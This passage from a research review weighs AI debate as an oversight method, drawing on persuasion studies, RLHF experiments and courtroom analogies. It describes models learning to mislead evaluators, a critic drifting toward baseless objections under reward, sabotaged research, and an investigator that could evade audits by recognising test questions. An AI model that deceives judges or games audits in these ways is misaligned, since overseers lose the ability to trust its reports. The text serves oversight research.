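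Debate protocols can limit this advantage by giving both sides the same number of words, as Khan and colleagues did. But a word limit reduces the number of claims by less than it reduces length. The restricted AI's messages were about four-fifths shorter, but it made only about two-thirds fewer claims.

### Persuasiveness and factual accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study in *Science*, tested best-of-n on people. In the study, 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. In one experiment, two Llama models wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a reward model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, checked 466,769 claims from across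 the study.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most persuasive reply (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling the largest Llama model to invent information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

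Selection helped commercial models less, adding 0.6 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models' replies may be more alike, which leaves less to choose from. In the two-sided model of best-of-n, the gain from search likewise depends on how much a side's arguments vary.

The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence. It made models 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be persuasive, but it also made some of them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o followed it, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

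In the conditions that the researchers identified as most persuasive, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation, and 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages for the whole study were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. Multiplying these figures gives about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 0.9, and about 15.5 accurate ones, compared with 4.7. Listeners therefore heard over three times as many accurate claims and about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

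The AI's errors don't seem to explain its persuasiveness. Telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive, and inaccurate claims had no extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The errors may be a by-product of pushing a model to make more factual claims.

But listeners were also bad at noticing errors. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). If human judges are no better at this, they will need an opponent or some form of checking to point out the errors.

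Most of these political questions have no right answer, so the two studies can measure only the accuracy of claims, not the accuracy of judges. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring judge accuracy. In the study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. Several leading models, when allowed to lie, could substantially raise or lower belief, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the AI that promoted the conspiracy as more informative than the one that argued against it.

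The truth did have some advantages. Arguments against the conspiracy produced more of the large changes in belief, and telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. That instruction would probably matter less in a political argument, where both sides usually have plenty of true facts to choose from. Verified quotations may protect a judge similarly, although debaters can still quote selectively.

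### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that ordinary RLHF could teach a model to mislead the people checking its work. The researchers trained small models to answer QuALITY questions about stories with a supporting argument and to write programs, using automatic stand-ins for human approval as the reward. People then had three minutes to check each answer, with the story available, or ten minutes to check each program, and earned more for correct decisions.

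Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it made their mistakes harder to spot. On the story questions, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' answers as on the untrained models' answers, so carelessness doesn't explain the difference.

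Later work has cast doubt on what caused these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story. A model trained this way could learn to make its answers convincing even though it couldn't learn to answer correctly.

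Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three training setups with full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the reward hacking didn't return. So the missing text explains the lack of learning better than it does the hacking. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, and they accept that rewarding human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

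The original study is now weak evidence about what ordinary RLHF does, but it is still relevant to debate. A reward model that has never seen the story resembles a judge who lacks the debaters' information and has no verified quotations. The fabrications that convinced the evaluators would have failed the software check that Khan and colleagues used to verify quotations. But Kenton and colleagues trained proposers on mathematics without a critic and found that giving the judge the whole problem doesn't always prevent hacking.

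### Why elections may say little about judges

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is almost no sign outside the laboratory of the effects we might expect if AI can out-persuade professionals. One campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and only 10% to 20% of those, or at most about one targeted voter in 300, stayed engaged for an hour or more. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

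The election result is weak evidence, because an advertisement isn't a conversation and many other things affect how people vote. The response rate is more informative. Tadepalli's explanation is that people in experiments have already agreed to pay attention, and their willingness to take part suggests they don't hold their beliefs very strongly.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also considers getting people's attention the main obstacle. Simon cites an estimate that persuading a voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is much smaller than the low price of generating text would suggest.

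In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) of the research organization Forethought gives the lack of visible effects more weight than the experiments and places AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion. Linch also doubts how much the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues shows. In it, AI raised donations to a charity by 21 pence and canvassers raised them by 7 pence, but participants were giving away part of a £1 bonus.

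Linch also describes a case in which AI did persuade people outside the laboratory. Researchers secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, and the accounts appeared to change more minds than about 98% of users did. People post there to have their opinions challenged, so the AI already had their attention.

Paid judges have to read the arguments they're given, so AI's failure to hold voters' attention is little reason to expect judges to resist persuasion. Judges may also lack strong beliefs, since developers need them most for questions the judges can't answer on their own.

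The effects fade, but this doesn't help a judge, who gives a verdict soon after reading the arguments, when they are strongest. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

There are better reasons to expect judges to be harder to mislead than participants in the political experiments, who had no correct verdict to reach. Developers can tell judges that an advocate may be defending a false answer, pay them for correct verdicts and give them time to check claims. But a bonus may not be enough. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators more for correct decisions, and the evaluators still accepted more wrong answers after the models were trained. The faults in that training affect what we can conclude about why the models learned to mislead,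 but people did find the resulting arguments convincing.

### No opponent to answer

None of these studies gave the listener a second advocate as capable as the first, so they are more relevant to consultancy than to debate. Their results fit Khan and colleagues' finding that judges became less accurate as lone consultants became more persuasive.

Listeners could argue back themselves, but they may be less likely to when they know they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person,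 which would make arguing with it seem pointless. A consultancy that relies on the judge to challenge the AI may therefore get fewer challenges than its designers expect.

A debate opponent has a reason to argue back whatever the judge does. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections could reverse the effect of arguments for a conspiracy theory, so people who have heard a misleading case can still be persuaded by the other side. But nobody defended the conspiracy theory against those corrections. In a debate, the first advocate could reply, and both advocates might have searched for their most persuasive arguments.

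An opponent could also point out inaccurate claims that listeners would otherwise miss. This may be difficult when an AI makes dozens of claims, since refuting a claim can take more words than making it. If both debaters learned to win by making more claims, the judge might hear more errors as well as more evidence from each side.

Khan and colleagues' experiment with human judges doesn't settle which effect would be larger, partly because an AI judge chose the arguments that people read. A direct test would use a reward model trained on human reactions, like the one in the 2025 study, to choose both sides' arguments on questions with known answers. Researchers could then strengthen the selection and measure how often people reached the right verdict, with and without an opponent.

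## How far the courtroom findings apply to AI debate

Researchers have compared AI debaters with human experts since the first debate experiments. *Writeup*, an early account of experiments with human debaters, argues that if laypeople can find a way to make experts give helpful answers, developers can use similar methods to train AI systems whose work they can't evaluate. Otherwise, training such systems will probably be hard too.

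Courts have long tried to get reliable help from paid advocates, and the lawyers' skill affects the result. A skeptic about debate might therefore argue:

1. A more skilled lawyer can change the verdict in a case.
2. Opposing debaters will be unequal, as opposing lawyers often are.
3. Optimization gives a debater the same kind of skill that a better lawyer has.
4. Debaters and lawyers have similar chances to learn a judge's weaknesses.
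5. The rules of debate protect the judge no better than the rules of court do.
6. Less accurate verdicts make debate less useful for oversight.

The skeptic concludes that optimizing debaters for persuasiveness makes debate a worse oversight tool.

Court records show that lawyers affect the outcomes of cases, but not whether the better lawyers corrected mistakes or caused them. Anyone who argues that optimizing for persuasiveness degrades AI debate still has to show that extra skill at persuasion will favor the wrong side.

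### Equal debaters in unequal roles

Self-play removes the kind of inequality that most court researchers study, and developers can also give both debaters the same number of attempts and the same time to think. Debaters in self-play are therefore more like the pairs of partisan students in Lind and colleagues' experiment than like the lawyers in a Philadelphia murder trial.

But equally skilled debaters can have unequal chances of winning. One answer may be easier to defend because it is true, because more quotations seem to support it, or because the judge already believes it. In 2025, Carro and colleagues found that models won more often when they defended their own opinions, probably in part because the judge shared many of them.

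One role may also be easier to play. Suppose having the right answer adds 100 Elo points to a debater's rating and speaking last adds 200 to the critic's. The proposer then trails by 100 points when its answer is correct and by 300 when it is wrong, so the judge accepts 36% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones. Without the critic's advantage, the judge would accept 64% and 36%. If half of the proposer's answers are correct, the critic's advantage lowers judge accuracy only from 64% to 60%. If 80% are correct, it lowers accuracy from 64% to 46%.

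When two debaters defend assigned answers, experimenters can have each side speak last in half of the debates and average the results. They can't do this when one debater always attacks what the other has written.

### Preparation, presentation and practice

Anderson and Heaton's interviews in Philadelphia suggest that better lawyers often win by doing more work before the trial. Best-of-n selects among arguments that a model has written from material it already has. The closest legal equivalent may be a lawyer who tries several opening statements on mock juries and uses the most successful one.

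In some debates, evidence and presentation are harder to separate. If one of 16 attempts quotes the decisive line of a story, or gives an input that makes a program fail, choosing the most persuasive attempt has much the same effect as hiring an investigator. Both best-of-n and training have led debaters to quote more from the hidden stories. When the judge cannot check anything, selection mostly improves presentation. Findings on well-prepared lawyers are therefore a reasonable guide to debates with checkable evidence, but probably too optimistic for debates without it.

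Lawyers also get much less practice than AI debaters get in training. Suppose a rhetorical tactic raises an advocate's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. An advocate would need about 1,560 trials with the tactic and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A lawyer with ten jury trials a year would need about 300 years to complete them, each before a different jury. Wells and colleagues ran 512 debates at every training step, all before the same judge, so they collected that many verdicts in about six steps. Reinforcement learning can learn from all of those verdicts, though it doesn't test tactics one at a time.

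Debaters trained against a judge can learn its weaknesses, which makes them more dangerous to it than lawyers are. Court records can't show how much more dangerous, because no lawyer has had such training. Using human judges wouldn't necessarily remove the danger. People are too slow to judge as many debates as training requires, so developers would probably train debaters against a model that imitates people, and the debaters could learn that model's weaknesses too.

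Developers can also give the judge more practice. Courts seldom learn whether their verdicts were right, but a judge model can train on thousands of questions with known answers, as Radhakrishnan's model did in 2023. This helps only if the tricks used during training resemble those that debaters use on questions nobody can check.

### Wrong verdicts can still teach the right lesson

A wrong verdict in court directly harms somebody, whereas a verdict in debate training matters because of what it teaches the proposer. The central claim of *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) is that research on scalable oversight should focus on learning. A judge might be able to use debate to confirm the answer to a problem even if training with debate wouldn't produce a model that can solve it.

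Deterrence works similarly to the proposer's incentive. Suppose the fine for dumping waste is $10,000, and courts convict 60% of guilty companies and 20% of innocent ones. A company that dumps waste raises its expected fine from $2,000 to $6,000, so the law discourages any dumping that would save less than $4,000. If aggressive prosecutors raise both conviction rates by 20 percentage points, courts fine many more innocent companies, but dumping still raises a company's expected fine by $4,000. Wells and colleagues' proposer could keep improving for the same reason.

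Studies of lawyers measure convictions and sentences, not the crimes that courts prevent, so they reveal little about what a proposer would learn. The Lausanne experiment did measure behavior before the dispute, but it didn't clearly show that the procedure changed how often doctors took care.

Debate can still be useful for training even if its verdicts become less accurate. Accuracy matters more when developers use a verdict to decide whether to trust a particular answer.

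### Court rules and their counterparts

Courts restrict what advocates may do and tell jurors how to treat what they hear. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* similarly defines debate protocols as rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the judge should evaluate their arguments. The table compares some court rules with their closest counterparts in debate.

| Court rule | Counterpart in debate | Tests with optimized debaters |
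|---|---|---|
| Authenticated exhibits | Verified quotations | Partial. Khan and colleagues used them with best-of-n, but nobody has varied n with and without them. |
| Page limits | Word limits | Yes. Without limits, Kenton and colleagues saw the critic win almost every debate and proposer accuracy collapse. |
| Equal funding | Equal search budgets | Partial. Radhakrishnan found that unequal trained debaters seriously affected accuracy, but nobody has reported a direct test of unequal n with assigned answers. |
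| Questions from the judge | Interactive judges | With best-of-n only. In Khan and colleagues' tests, questions didn't help human judges and made AI judges less accurate. |
| Neutral experts | Critics told to be honest | Yes. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, these critics became as adversarial as the others. |
| Juries | Judge panels | Partial. Majority votes helped Khan and colleagues' AI judge in debate, but Carro and colleagues tested mixed panels only on unoptimized debates. |
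| Redirect examination | A final reply by the proposer | Yes. It helped Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge but not the normal one. |

Word limits have some of the clearest support, although the runs without them were preliminary. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that word limits may also help human judges.

Courts can also punish dishonesty after the trial. A witness who invents evidence may face prosecution, and a lawyer who knowingly presents it may lose the right to practice. An AI debater that invents a quotation usually risks losing only that debate. Penalties for lying helped in one of the experiments on competing experts. Wells and colleagues suggest a penalty for baseless criticism, but it would work only if the judge could recognize that the criticism was baseless.

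Other rules are possible only with AI. A dishonest debater may use a vague term and decide what it means after reading the opponent's reply. Developers can prevent this by asking a copy of the debater, saved before the reply, to define the term. A court can't return a witness to the moment before they heard the other side. Barnes and Christiano found problems in their early experiments and changed the protocol to fix them, but then discovered obfuscated arguments, which were much harder to prevent.

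### Why an instruction to be neutral isn't enough

Court-appointed experts have less reason to take sides because they get paid whichever side wins. Kenton and colleagues' "honest broker" critic still received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution. The instruction to act as an honest broker influenced what the critic wrote at first, but the reward determined what it learned to write more often.

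Suppose this critic reviews a correct solution eight times. In seven reviews it confirms that the solution is correct, but each time one of the judge's eight votes still goes against the proposer, so the critic's reward is 0.125. In the other review it makes a far-fetched objection and four votes go against the proposer, for a reward of 0.5. The average reward is about 0.17, so training makes the honest reviews slightly less likely and the objection much more likely. With enough training, the critic may object almost every time, even though it is still prompted to confirm correct solutions.

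To encourage neutrality, developers would have to reward the critic equally for confirming a correct solution and for exposing a wrong one. They could do this on questions with known answers and hope the behavior carries over to questions without them, but the critic that Kenton and colleagues rewarded for correct verdicts improved only slowly.

The developers could also give the critic a fixed reward, like an expert's flat fee, which amounts to not training it. The critic then wouldn't learn to mislead the judge, but it also wouldn't get better at finding errors or lose the biases it already has.

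### A neutral investigator for the judge

An inquisitorial protocol would replace the two advocates with a model whose task is to answer the judge's questions. It might work as follows:

1. Developers give the investigator the question, the relevant documents and the ability to run code, but hide the proposer's answer.
2. The investigator spends the same amount of computation on each plausible answer and reports the best evidence for and against each one.
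3. The judge asks questions. The investigator supports every reply with a verified quotation, a calculation or a test result, or admits that it doesn't know.
4. The judge reads the proposer's answer, asks about any doubtful steps, and estimates the probability that the answer is correct.

The investigator's reward never depends on the verdict. In Irving and colleagues' vacation example, the investigator would volunteer that even an expedited passport takes two weeks, a fact that a consultant assigned to defend Bali would leave out.

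The main debate experiments compare debate with consultancy or with a judge working alone, so they don't show whether a neutral investigator would do better. The closest evidence is mixed. In Block and co-authors' simulated trials, the better procedure depended on whether the opponent had a clue to the hidden fact. Elasky and colleagues' critic, which helped several judges, was in some ways closer to an investigator than to an advocate, because it could agree with the proposer. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) found debate little or no better than a lone judge at detecting sabotaged AI safety research. Parallel investigators, each looking for particular kinds of sabotage, did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of noise.

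The most serious objection is that the investigator may be untrustworthy. Developers turn to debate because they can't assume a capable model will be honest, and a lone investigator has no opponent to expose a lie or an omission. If the investigator steers the judge toward a particular verdict, the protocol becomes a consultancy in which the judge believes the consultant is neutral. This may be worse than ordinary consultancy, since people tend to trust neutral experts more. An honest investigator can also miss things, and the judge may not know what to ask.

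Developers could audit the investigator by mixing in questions with known answers. If it misleads the judge on a random 2% of questions, an audit of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one such case. That chance falls to 63% if the investigator recognizes half of the audit questions and behaves well on those, and to zero if it recognizes all of them.

Some researchers hope to build a model that deserves this trust. In April 2026, Robert Wiblin interviewed the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio about "Scientist AI", a proposed honest predictor. Bengio believes developers can turn it into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt the approach would be that technically sound in practice and worry that it will arrive too late to matter.

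Another option is to keep the two debaters and let them suggest questions for the investigator, much as lawyers do in European trials. The debaters would point the judge to weaknesses in the investigator's report, and the investigator would supply evidence that neither debater had an incentive to mention. But debaters trained to win might learn to suggest questions that create unjustified doubt, which was the problem with cross-examination in Fluet and Lanzi's model.

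### Whether better rules can keep up

The case for debate depends on developers being able to improve the rules as debaters find ways around them. Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 proposal, is now chief scientist at Resolution, a nonprofit that studies how to align superintelligence. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, he compared the problem to Lyndon Johnson's time as US Senate majority leader. Johnson could choose when to call a vote, so he watched the chamber and called it when enough of his opponents had left. Irving called this a badly designed game. An equally shrewd senator on the other side could have pointed out the trick, and the Senate could have changed the rule.

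Wells and colleagues likewise noticed their critic's back-stab strategy and proposed a rule change to stop it. But they could see what was wrong by reading the transcripts, just as other senators could have understood a complaint about Johnson, and rules are harder to fix when nobody recognizes the strategy that exploits them.

In August 2026, Irving and the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), each began by stating beliefs he thought the other might reject. Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment (aligning AI far more capable than people) to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving indicated strong disagreement.

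If Yudkowsky is right, a sound protocol might not be enough, because developers would also have to run it well and respond properly to warning signs. A more specific argument is that strong debaters will defeat any human judge. People make consistent mistakes, and a much more capable debater may find some that nobody knows about. An honest opponent can warn the judge, but the same judge has to evaluate both the warning and the dishonest debater's reply.

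False answers wouldn't necessarily win most debates, since both debaters might manipulate the judge equally well. But the verdicts still wouldn't help developers identify the truth or reward the proposer for learning it.

Today's experiments can't settle the disagreement. Human judges did well in Khan and colleagues' study, but the debaters were early GPT-4 models and the judges could rely on verified quotations. The AI that out-persuaded experts in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had no second AI to oppose it. Irving writes that experiments since the discovery of obfuscated arguments have been too underpowered to detect the problem, and hopes for more studies with human participants.

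Although Irving disagrees with Yudkowsky, he told Reed that AI companies' current safety plans, which combine character training, scalable oversight and monitoring, could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects a "phase shift" when models become more capable than people, and none of today's data comes from models beyond that point.

Irving is also wary of assuming that good behavior will carry over to new situations. At DeepMind, his team trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist. After they also trained it on poetry, its factual answers remained acceptable, but it wrote racist poems. Likewise, a debater that is honest on questions developers can check might not be honest on questions they can't.

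Resolution plans to use mathematical models and scaled-down experiments to study problems that may appear only in AI above human level. Irving argues that proving a method can't work would also be useful, because it could show companies what to abandon or help justify slowing down. He wants governments to slow AI development now, before anyone knows which methods will work on superintelligence.
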